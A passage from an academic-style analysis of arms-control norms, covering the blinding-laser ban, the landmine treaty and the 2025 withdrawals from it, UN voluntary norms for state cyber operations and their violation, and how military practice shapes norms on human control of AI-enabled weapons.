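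The blinding laser ban is a good answer to the objection that autonomy is too broad to ban, because armies could keep autonomous systems that intercept missiles or attack radars, much as they kept laser range-finders. It is a weaker answer to the objection that autonomous weapons are too valuable to give up, because drones that hunt soldiers are among the weapons armies want most. The United States and Russia could both do without blinding rifles, but in November 2026 both opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

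Violations of a ban on unsupervised attacks would also be harder to prove than violations of the laser ban. An eye specialist can find a laser burn in an injured soldier's eye, and investigators can examine a captured laser to see what it was built to do. A soldier killed by a drone has the same wounds whether or not a person approved the attack. A ban could borrow the protocol's formula and cover any weapon that has unsupervised attacks on people as "one of" its functions, but a software update could then turn a lawful drone into a prohibited one.

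The laser case therefore shows how to draft a ban on one use of a technology without giving up its other uses, but it offers little evidence about whether major powers will accept such a ban on a weapon they value.

### The three tests

The conference could have ended without a ban. Governments had rejected or ignored the proposal for two decades, the United States opposed it nine months before it was adopted, and the US Army was preparing to buy a weapon of the kind campaigners wanted to ban. If Sweden had not pressed for a vague reference to new protocols, or if Human Rights Watch had published its report a year later, the conference might well have dealt only with mines.

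The evidence for feedback is modest. Once the programmes were cancelled, no manufacturer was lobbying for orders and no soldiers were trained to use the weapons, so a return became less likely each year. Lawyers who review new weapons for parties to the protocol must now check them against Article 1. But no organisation has staff and inspectors to defend the rule, and there is no record of officials saying they would like such a weapon but that the consequences of leaving the protocol would be too serious.

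No powerful state is known to have wanted to be free of the ban since 1995, so it is largely untested. High-energy lasers have not changed this, because armies want them for destroying drones and missiles. The incidents at sea and in the air come closest to a challenge. China's claim that its coast guard was only measuring distance suggests that governments prefer not to openly defend pointing lasers at people. But they would probably make similar excuses without the protocol, because dazzling a pilot or a ship's crew is dangerous and provocative in any case.

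## Banning a weapon already in use: landmines

The conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 failed to agree on landmines, which armies had been laying in huge numbers since the Second World War. Two years later, 122 governments signed a treaty giving up anti-personnel mines altogether. Mines are the best evidence that states can ban a weapon their armies already hold, and also of what happens to a ban when its members feel threatened, since five European governments decided in 2025 to leave the treaty.

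An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or trips a wire. Armies lay them to slow infantry, to defend ground with few soldiers, and to stop enemy engineers from removing the larger mines that destroy tanks. Many stay live for decades, so a farmer or a child can set one off long after the war has ended.

### Two attempts inside the CCW

Governments adopted the first specific rules on landmines in 1980, as Protocol II of the CCW. The protocol barred armies from aiming mines at civilians or laying them indiscriminately, and required them to record the location of planned minefields. It covered only wars between states, but much of the worst mining of the 1980s took place in civil wars such as those in Angola and Cambodia. It also did not restrict production or stockpiling.

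The amended protocol of May 1996 closed some of these gaps. It extended the rules to civil wars and required every anti-personnel mine to contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find. At least 90 per cent of mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up feature had to disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. But an army could lay long-lived mines by hand if it fenced and guarded the area, and governments could delay some of the most expensive requirements for nine years. Any party could block a stricter text, and the states that relied most on mines did so.

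### The Ottawa process

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992 to seek a complete ban, and Belgium passed the first national ban in 1995. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 sympathetic states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At the close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada then worked closely with campaigners and a group of small and middle powers, and deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament bodies. Some campaigners now propose the same route for autonomous weapons.

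Leaving the CCW changed who could shape the text. Austria wrote the first draft, and only governments that accepted the aim of a ban took full part in the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. They could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so a single government could not block it as it could have under a consensus rule. The United States arrived late and asked for exceptions for Korea and for the mines it packed together with anti-tank mines, more time to comply, stricter verification, and an easier way to withdraw for a state whose vital interests were threatened. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

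Each member of the treaty promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields, although it can ask for more time for clearance. Members can't attach reservations. The treaty permits mines aimed at vehicles and devices that a soldier sets off by hand. It had the 40 ratifications it needed by September 1998 and entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any multilateral arms treaty before it.

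### Counting support in 1997

Finnemore and Sikkink put the minimum for a cascade at a third of all states, or about 62 of the UN's 185 members in 1997. The known counts of states come mostly from conferences and measure different things.

| Date | States | What they had done | Share of UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | 50 | Endorsed the aim of a ban in Ottawa | 27% |
| February 1997 | 111 | Attended talks on the draft in Vienna | Includes doubters |
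| April 1997 | About 120 | Attended talks on verification in Bonn | Includes doubters |
| May 1997 | 60 | Supported a ban, by Finnemore and Sikkink's figure | 32% |
| June 1997 | 97 | Signed a declaration in Brussels promising to conclude a treaty that year | 52% |
| September 1997 | About 90 | Took full part in drafting the treaty in Oslo | 49% |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty | 66% |

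Support grew by only ten states in the seven months to May, when it came close to a third of all states, and then by 37 in the next month or so. This fits the threshold claim. But some of the jump is probably due to timing, since the Brussels conference in June gave governments something to sign. Britain changed its policy in May because voters had elected a Labour government that opposed mines, and France elected a new government weeks later. A conference of African governments in South Africa also backed the ban in May, so some countries moved as a group. In December 1996, the UN General Assembly had urged states to pursue a ban, with no votes against and only ten abstentions, so many governments were already sympathetic to a ban when the official count of supporters was still 50.

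In Granovetter's terms, many governments seem to have had fairly low thresholds for joining, and Axworthy's deadline gave them an occasion to act. The evidence that latecomers joined because others had is weaker than it is for women's suffrage. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which have the largest stocks, have never joined.

### How campaigners made an ordinary weapon look wrong

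For most of the twentieth century, few people thought of mines as fundamentally different from shells or bullets. In a 1998 study of the campaign to ban them, Richard Price explains the change in attitude largely by grafting, which means tying a new norm to one that people already accept. He stresses that grafting takes both active persuasion and an older norm that happens to be available.

Campaigners tied mines most firmly to the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. An officer may intend a mine for enemy soldiers, and lawyers had usually judged the decision to lay it by what the officer knew at the time. Campaigners asked people to judge the mine over the whole time it could explode. On that view, a mine is indiscriminate in time, much as a badly aimed bomb is indiscriminate in space, because nobody can know who will be walking near it in ten years.

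Campaigners also drew on the old principle against needless suffering. Red Cross surgeons described how the blast drives soil, grass and bits of shoe up into the leg, so that victims often need several operations, and how injured children need new artificial limbs as they grow. Campaigners also compared mines with poison gas, calling them weapons of mass destruction in slow motion. The comparison supported their demand to outlaw mines entirely, as the Chemical Weapons Convention had outlawed chemical weapons in 1993, whereas the CCW had only regulated the use of mines. The Ottawa treaty's opening promise, including the words "never under any circumstances" and a duty not to help anyone else break the rule, follows the chemical treaty almost exactly.

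Price adds that campaigners shifted the burden of proof, so that armies had to explain why they needed mines. The Red Cross commissioned a retired British officer, Patrick Blagden, to examine 26 conflicts, and he found little evidence that mines had decided any of them. The argument that mines were not decisive was important to the campaign in the 1990s, but it was also the part of the case that a new war could most easily undermine.

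Grafting explains the form of the argument against landmines better than its success. People have compared many weapons to gas, and a campaign against napalm in the 1970s won only partial limits despite equally terrible pictures. But there is good evidence that the argument had a lasting effect. The United States has defended its own mines mainly by saying that they destroy themselves, and so concedes that a mine that stays active for decades is hard to justify.

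### What armies did afterwards

More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the yearly survey by the ICBL's researchers, lists only 12 states outside the treaty as producers. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight were listed because they had not promised to stop for good. Open trade between governments had almost ended by the late 1990s.

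Members also destroyed their stockpiles. Global Rift reports that, according to the 2026 survey, 94 countries have finished doing so, destroying more than 55 million mines in total. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia. Ninety-nine states had mined land in 1999, and 57 still did in 2024.

The destroyed stocks are the most convincing sign that the treaty changed conduct, since an army that had simply lost interest in mines could have left them in its depots. This also counts against Rabitz's expectation that late rules change little. A late rule probably worked here because armies didn't depend much on anti-personnel mines, even though the weapon was old and widespread. The mines were cheap and simple, few companies relied on them for income, and commanders could use anti-tank mines and artillery instead.

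Casualties are a poorer measure, partly because the surveyors' count includes people hurt by other unexploded munitions and by the home-made mines that armed groups plant in many countries. The count was below 4,000 in 2013 but reached 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020 according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes much of the rise to the civil war in Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and to Syria, where people were going home through old minefields. More worrying, factory-made anti-personnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011, according to *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) from MAG, the British mine-clearance charity.

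The norm against anti-personnel mines seems to have restrained states outside the treaty mostly when they weren't fighting near their own territory. Global Rift suggests that the major holdouts largely avoided these mines for years, which is true of the United States but much less true of others. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, finds only one isolated American use, in Afghanistan in 2002, no new production, and no transfers until 2024. Russia, however, used mines in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border in the crisis of 2001 and 2002.

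### Five withdrawals

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both sides laid vast numbers of mines. Almost a quarter of Ukraine may now be contaminated. In 2023 deep Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive. Much of the effect came from anti-tank mines, artillery and drones, but it still became harder to argue that mines don't matter. In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April.

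A member can leave on six months' notice. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates on which the five governments gave notice.

| State | Year it joined | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
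| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five had joined years after the treaty entered into force. Finland and Poland, which had long worried about their eastern borders, were among the last European countries to join. This fits the idea that states joining late in a cascade are often conforming, and that states that conform are less committed than those that join out of conviction.

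Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, Abramson reports. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) says the Polish and Finnish plans involve millions of mines. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of the danger to civilians. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 to meet its treaty duties, so it is now paying to replace roughly what it destroyed. None of the five is among the states that ABC News' summary of the 2026 survey lists as having newly used mines.

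The five states that withdrew faced few diplomatic consequences. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak, while some other delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the states that left. Because the five left at about the same time and gave the same reason, they also shared whatever blame there was.

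So far the withdrawals haven't set off a cascade of further exits. The treaty had 166 members in December 2025 and has 162 now, because five left and Lebanon joined. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines.

### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did, because if a member is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so in their view it still binds Ukraine.

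The clause has kept Ukraine in the treaty, but the 2026 survey found that its army had used mines, and the 2025 survey cited Ukrainian social media posts suggesting that companies and individuals were making them. When Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered mines around the town of Izium, officials said that Ukraine was honouring its obligations. The government now says that it has suspended those obligations for the duration of the war, which challenges the ban more directly than breaking it while claiming to comply. Global Rift quotes the foreign ministry as arguing that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

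American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed each time the presidency changed party. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the Obama and Biden administrations limited their use to Korea, while the first Trump administration let commanders use self-destructing ones anywhere. In late 2024 Biden made an exception to his policy by announcing that the United States would send mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, revoked Biden's policy. Its interim rules remove all geographic limits, let regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, and stop the destruction of mines that still work. The department mainly argues that mines let forces hold ground with fewer soldiers and munitions.

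The same memorandum keeps a long-standing commitment not to use mines that stay live indefinitely. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days, even if soldiers lay it by hand, which goes further than the CCW requires. For mines scattered from a distance, the department cites the 1996 protocol as a legal obligation. The United States now says it follows the weak rules that disappointed campaigners in 1996. It accepted them easily because it already had self-destructing mines and had pressed for rules that favoured them. The five European countries that left the ban are also still parties to the 1996 protocol, which is now the main treaty limiting the mines they plan to make. Russia is a party too, but it has still used mines on a mass scale in Ukraine.

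### Do norms die?

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) dispute the idea that widespread violation kills a norm. Other scholars had declared several norms dead or dying, including those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. Percy and Sandholtz think these scholars made two mistakes. They treated each norm separately, when norms belong to larger structures that help sustain them. They also measured a norm's strength by how many states comply, although compliance rises and falls and a norm can recover after long periods of violation.

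They find that instead of dying, a norm can become obsolete because the conduct it governs no longer matters, be replaced by another norm, or be modified by states, for example through added exceptions. A norm disappears completely only when the whole area of life it regulates disappears.

The mine withdrawals support part of this. The ban rests on the older norm that armies must spare civilians, and none of the five governments has rejected that norm. They gave notice, waited six months and explained their decisions, as governments do when they think a rule matters. Most members stayed in the treaty. On a sympathetic reading, the norm is changing from "no anti-personnel mines" towards "no mines that outlast the fighting", with an exception for countries that fear invasion.

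This theory is hard to prove wrong, because if a norm survives as long as it exists "in any form", nearly every retreat counts as modification. A ban that forbade Finland to own mines in 2025 and no longer does so in 2026 has failed in Finland, even if some of the principle behind it survives. Percy and Sandholtz argue persuasively that norms can recover, and their long view is a useful warning against reading too much into two years. But whether a ban will protect people in the next war depends on whether it restrains armies that want the weapon, and compliance is the right measure of that.

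The mines built by the states leaving the treaty should help show how far the norm has weakened. If those states build mines that destroy themselves, and map and fence the minefields, "modification" will be a fair description. If they lay cheap mines that last for decades, the norm will have lost most of its force along that border.

### The three tests

In 1996 the outcome was still uncertain. Governments had just adopted weaker rules, the United States preferred to continue in a forum that worked by consensus, and most diplomats doubted that a ban was possible. Some tightening was likely anyway, because many countries had already stopped exporting mines. A ban without exceptions was much less certain, and it owed a lot to Axworthy's deadline and to voting rules that let the majority reject American amendments.

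Feedback is easier to find here than for blinding lasers. Members destroyed their stocks and closed production lines, so returning to mines means paying for both again. Many passed laws that made using mines a crime. ICBL researchers publish violations every year, and members have to defend their records at annual meetings. Eide cited the damage to the norm as a reason not to leave, and the laser case had no similar evidence from an official. But these obstacles were modest. Finland was willing to buy a million mines, and nobody penalized it.

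Changed interests have tested the mine ban harder than the laser ban or the rule against claiming the Moon, and the result is mixed. The states that felt most threatened by Russia left the treaty or stopped observing it. The great powers never joined, so they provide no comparable test. The other members have kept to it, but most have had little reason to want mines back, so their staying is weak evidence of lock-in. Norway's decision to stay is better evidence, because Norway had some of the same reasons to leave as Finland.

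## Agreed words and contrary practice: cyber operations

The five governments that left the landmine treaty gave notice and explained why. No government has renounced the UN's norms for cyber operations, which are intrusions into someone else's computers to spy, disrupt or destroy. Governments agreed early on what states should not do with such operations, but their intelligence services and armed forces carried on, and some governments have attacked the power grids and other services that the norms cover.

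### Eleven voluntary norms

Russia first raised the subject of cyber operations at the UN General Assembly in 1998. Since then the UN has convened six groups of governmental experts from a limited number of states and two working groups open to every member (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). In 2013 the third expert group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers. The group's report also mentions a rival approach, a draft code of conduct that China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had circulated. The experts did not settle how existing law applies, or whether states needed new law as well.

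The next group, with members from 20 states including the United States, Russia and China, produced the list of norms that governments still use. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms. Under three of them, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, damage critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, or harm another country's computer emergency teams. Under the others, states should take steps such as reporting software flaws and protecting their own infrastructure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States had pressed for the norms on infrastructure and emergency teams, while much else in the report repeated earlier texts.

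The infrastructure norm has a large loophole. It covers a state's activity only if that activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts added that norms do not prohibit anything the law allows. Because governments disagreed about what the law allows, each could decide for itself what the norm prohibited.

In 2017 a group of 25 states tried and failed to agree on a report about how international law applies to cyber operations. The United States wanted the report to confirm that states may defend themselves against cyberattacks and may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps in response to another state's unlawful act. The draft also affirmed that the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Russia, China and Cuba objected, according to *Back to Square One* by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. *Explanation of Position*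 (Markoff, 2017) gives the American view that the draft fell short of the group's mandate.

The General Assembly then approved two parallel processes, an expert group proposed by the United States and a working group for all members proposed by Russia. Despite the rivalry, both groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms in 2021. The experts added several pages of guidance on how to carry out the norms, but no new norm. That December the Assembly welcomed the results in a resolution sponsored jointly by the United States and Russia.

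A second working group met for eleven week-long sessions and adopted its report by consensus in July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) again endorses the eleven norms and restates five of them. Footnotes trace most of its paragraphs on norms to earlier reports. The report also repeats a sentence from 2013 saying that additional norms could be developed over time.

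The group's main achievement was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that the session, held in March 2026, elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair but did not agree on an agenda, because Iran and Russia wanted changes. Delegates adopted the agenda when the first full session opened on 20 July. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, shows that they spent the week on threats, norms, law and help for poorer states, and argued over which outside organisations could attend. Two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states to protect it, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Mechanism has not yet changed the list.

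### Why governments have not added to the list

Delegations spoke more than 800 times about norms between 2021 and 2025. Kastelic lists proposals for new norms from China, Russia, Iran, South Africa, Bangladesh, El Salvador and Kazakhstan, but none gained consensus.

Many of the proposals would have helped one side at the other's expense. Russia wanted a norm against "hostile information campaigns" through the mass media, which could help governments justify censorship. It also wanted to restrain states that dominate information technology, which best describes the United States. A third Russian proposal, against unsubstantiated accusations of hacking, would mostly burden the Western governments that make them. Iran wanted a norm against using technology to put economic or political pressure on other states, which could cover some American sanctions. Under a consensus rule, each side can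 block the other's additions, so the old list stays in place.

Governments also disagree about what voluntary norms are for. Russia argues that they benefit states with more advanced technology, and in 2023 it presented the outline of a binding convention. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), it calls the automatic application of existing law to cyberspace "unacceptable". Cuba fears that discussing the laws of war amounts to accepting war in cyberspace, and would rather keep the technology for peaceful use. The United States, Canada, Germany and others reply that the problem is that states don't comply with existing rules. They also have reason to be wary of treaty negotiations, which could suggest that existing law doesn't already bind states.

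In July 2025, France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand asked to delete passages about developing new norms, which they considered premature, according to Digital Watch. Brazil, Egypt and South Africa were among those who thought states could implement existing norms and develop new ones at the same time. The final report adopted this position, which everyone could accept because it did not commit any state to do either. Russia was still pressing for binding agreements at the July 2026 session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

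Proposals about AI met the same resistance. South Africa suggested a norm against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems, while Russia objected to treating AI as a topic separate from information security.

Cyber diplomacy fits only half of Rabitz's theory of technology rules. The content of the norms has barely changed, as he would expect, but they have become no more binding in eleven years. The superpowers shared an interest in a binding space treaty. In cyberspace, however, Russia wants a treaty that the United States sees as a threat to its interests, while the United States wants Russia to accept legal interpretations that Russia sees as a licence to retaliate.

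### Power cuts, NotPetya and planted malware

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly welcomed the eleven norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the networks of three power companies after employees opened infected email attachments. That afternoon they took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers. They also erased files, and they flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the power cut. Engineers restored the supply within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, another attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's supply for an hour.

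The NotPetya cyberattack began on 27 June 2017, four days after the United States published its explanation of the failed UN talks. The attackers had hidden malicious software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no way to recover their data. It spread through company networks far beyond Ukraine and severely disrupted the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

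The attacks continued after governments reaffirmed the norms in 2021. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the American company Viasat ran and Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In December 2025 hackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. Poland blamed Russia for the attacks, which did not interrupt heat or power supplies.

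Other intruders have gained access to infrastructure without yet damaging it. In 2023 and 2024 the United States and its allies reported that a Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had been in some of them for at least five years. American officials judged that the networks were of little use for spying and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. China denied responsibility. The United States has itself reportedly placed malware in Russia's power grid. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, cites such planted malware as evidence that states often honour the norms "in the breach".

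Whether planting malware breaks the infrastructure norm is less clear than Meyer suggests. The norm covers activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure or impairs its operation, and dormant malware does neither. The drafters left out preparation for damage, which is now probably more common than the damage itself.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists publicly known state-sponsored incidents since 2005 in its Cyber Operations Tracker. The tracker names 34 countries as suspected sponsors, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77 per cent of the operations. It lists 76 operations for 2019, most of them espionage, which the 2015 norms do not forbid. The figures depend on what governments and security companies choose to publish, so they probably undercount American and allied operations. They also can't show whether the norms prevented any attacks,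 since no one can count the operations that governments decided against.

### Who blamed the attackers, and what it cost them

| Operation | Public attribution | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Ukraine within days; Britain in February 2020 | EU sanctions in July 2020; American charges against six Russian officers that October |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Britain, the United States and allies in February 2018 | American sanctions in March 2018; the EU sanctions and American charges of 2020 also covered it |
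| Viasat, February 2022 | The EU, Britain and the United States in May 2022 | Hard to separate from the sanctions over the invasion |
| Albania's government, July 2022 | Albania and the United States in September 2022 | Albania cut relations with Iran; American sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | The United States and allies in May 2023 | American agents removed malware from hundreds of hijacked routers |

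The attributions became quicker and began to refer to the UN norms. In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" but didn't mention the 2015 list. By 2022 the EU described the Viasat attack as contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. When Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's online public services that July, the White House cited the commitment not to damage infrastructure that serves the public.

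Even so, the penalties were light. The six Russian officers remain out of reach, and their military unit kept attacking Ukraine. The security company Mandiant found that the unit caused another power cut in October 2022, during a missile bombardment. Albania imposed the clearest diplomatic penalty of any government in the table, but the relationship it gave up was already very poor.

The threat of American sanctions may have reduced Chinese commercial hacking for a time. In September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions into foreign companies, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and by August 2015 it was preparing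 sanctions. China was also reorganising its armed forces and prosecuting corrupt officers, which may have reduced unofficial hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The timing suggests that American pressure and changes inside China did more to reduce the hacking than the promise did.

### Empty words, a yardstick or tacit permission

In *The Evolution of Cyber War* (2015), Brian Mazanec compared the histories of chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons. He concluded that norms limiting a new weapon take hold mainly when powerful states think the limits serve their own interests. It also helps if states agree on a norm before the weapon is fully developed or widespread, or can connect the new norm to an older one. By these criteria, norms limiting cyber weapons were unlikely to take hold, because several major powers already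 had the weapons, valued them and kept them secret. Mazanec expected powerful states to resist limits, and thought that norms against using cyber weapons might never reach a tipping point.

He was largely right about conduct but less right about words, since the General Assembly has endorsed the 2015 norms without a vote and no state openly opposed them in the second working group. This support far exceeds the third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a cascade. But governments could join without committing to much because the text was voluntary and its key restraint was vague, so the wide support is weak evidence of how much they were willing to give up.

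The norms may still have some influence. Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya, and China for Volt Typhoon, when each could have claimed a right to act as it did. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such defensiveness as a sign that a norm exists. These denials are weak evidence, though, because hackers also deny their work to protect their methods and avoid retaliation. The United States has been less defensive. After its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump credited a power cut in Caracas to "a certain expertise that we have", which many took to mean a cyberattack. The remark was closer to a boast than an excuse, but it did not openly reject the infrastructure norm that Washington had promoted in 2015, because a military may sometimes lawfully attack a power supply in wartime.

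In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Martha Finnemore, co-author of the life cycle model, and the lawyer Duncan Hollis argue that diplomats pay too much attention to lists of norms and too little to the processes that create and change them. A norm needs a group that identifies with it, a specific behaviour, a sense that the behaviour is right or wrong, and shared expectations within the group. Persuasion, incentives and socialisation, by which newcomers learn what the group expects, can strengthen any of these. So the choice of who takes part may matter as much as the text. This explains why Iran and Cuba still complain that too few states wrote the 2015 norms, and why many governments valued a working group that repeated them.

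In a later article, Finnemore and Hollis apply the same idea to accusations. A government that publicly blames another for a cyberattack can show others what it considers unacceptable, even if it fails to punish the attacker. If other governments repeat the charge, the norm becomes clearer. The references to UN norms in 2022 fit this account and are the best evidence that the 2015 list has some effect. But most accusations come from the United States and its allies and are aimed at their rivals, whereas a shared standard would require governments to criticise their allies as well.

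States' silence may matter more than the list or the accusations. When the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, few governments called it unlawful. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cyber operations in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) and found that both attackers and victims often preferred silence or ambiguity to legal argument. Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026) reports that only 37 states, less than a fifth of the UN's members, have published their positions on what the law requires.

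If governments tolerate a type of cyber operation for long enough, they may come to regard it as normal. It is doubtful that this tolerance changes customary law, because silence counts only when a state was in a position to react, and a government may not know who broke into its networks or may not want to reveal how it found out. Tolerance more plausibly changes what governments expect. Most states now seem to take espionage for granted, and governments have responded to planted malware mainly by removing it and warning their own companies. Destructive attacks on civilian services in peacetime still draw public condemnation. Gaining access to infrastructure has therefore probably become normal, while the norm retains some force against using that access to cause damage. A similar gap between norms and practice could open over AI-enabled targeting if armies adopt it before most governments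 have taken a position.

### The three tests

The agreed wording could have been different. China and Russia had a rival code, and the infrastructure norm was included partly because the United States wanted it. It is less clear whether the failure of 2017 could have been avoided. *The Year in Review*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that some accounts put agreement at about 95 per cent of the text and blame Cuba's last-minute resistance, while others hold that the collapse was inevitable. The same disagreements about law reappeared in 2025, which supports the second view. A treaty was never likely, and neither was an early end to state hacking, which the major powers had found useful long before 2015.

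Feedback protects the agreed text, because each report builds on the last and the consensus rule makes repeating old wording much easier than changing it. The Global Mechanism exists partly to carry out the norms, and governments have created checklists and a directory of contacts for the same purpose. The list of norms is also becoming a model for other subjects. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what it could offer talks on military AI. A separate feedback sustains the contrary practice. A state that has spent years getting into a rival's grid would give up a means of deterrence by withdrawing. It also couldn't check whether the rival had withdrawn too, because rivals cannot inspect each other's networks for malware without gaining the access that they want to forbid.

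Only the wording of the norms has become hard to change. It survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine and three changes of government in Washington. In 2025 the second Trump administration rejected the final report's references to gender and the UN's development goals, but not its norms. A government that can interpret a voluntary text as it likes has little reason to leave it. When restraint would have meant giving up an advantage, Russia launched cyberattacks anyway, during peace talks over eastern Ukraine and again during the full-scale war.

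## How military use sets expectations about AI in weapons

In cyber operations, governments kept the agreed wording while acting against it, but with AI in weapons, armed forces may be deciding what the agreed wording means. Most governments say that people must keep control over the use of force. But a soldier who has a few seconds to cancel an attack and one who has studied the target for an hour can both count as being in control. Through routine use, armed forces may settle how much control is enough before diplomats do.

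### Standards that nobody negotiates

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle starts with people arguing in public for a new standard of conduct. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that standards also grow out of how armed forces develop, test and use weapons. They distinguish fundamental norms about what is morally or legally right, such as sparing civilians, from procedural norms about what works well inside an organisation, such as reacting quickly to a threat. They think procedural norms also shape fundamental ones, so that people gradually come to see what is efficient as right. Scholars usually assume that procedures only carry out the fundamental norms.

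Suppose a navy buys a gun that fires automatically because incoming missiles are too fast for a crew to shoot down by hand. Engineers decide how many seconds the operator has to stop it, and instructors teach recruits to trust it. Allied navies buy the same gun and copy the training. Twenty years later, an officer who asks whether the operator really controls the gun will hear that operating it means trusting it and having a few seconds to stop it. The practice has become a norm without anyone proposing it, so there was no occasion to oppose it.

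Bode and Huelss argue that routine use creates a status quo that is hard to challenge and makes it harder to agree on binding rules. They do not claim that it makes customary law. Too few states have such weapons, and there is little sign that those states think the law requires or permits what they do. Bode (2025) applies the argument about routine use to human control in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. States accept the principle of human control in several declarations, but what it requires is unclear, and established patterns of use determine what it means in practice.

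Bode and Huelss (2017) earlier cited the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined agreed norms. Percy and Sandholtz weaken that example by rejecting the view that such violations ended the norm, since practice can damage a rule without replacing it.

### How air defence operators became supervisors

The best evidence for the argument comes from decades-old weapons. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and examined accidents involving four of them.

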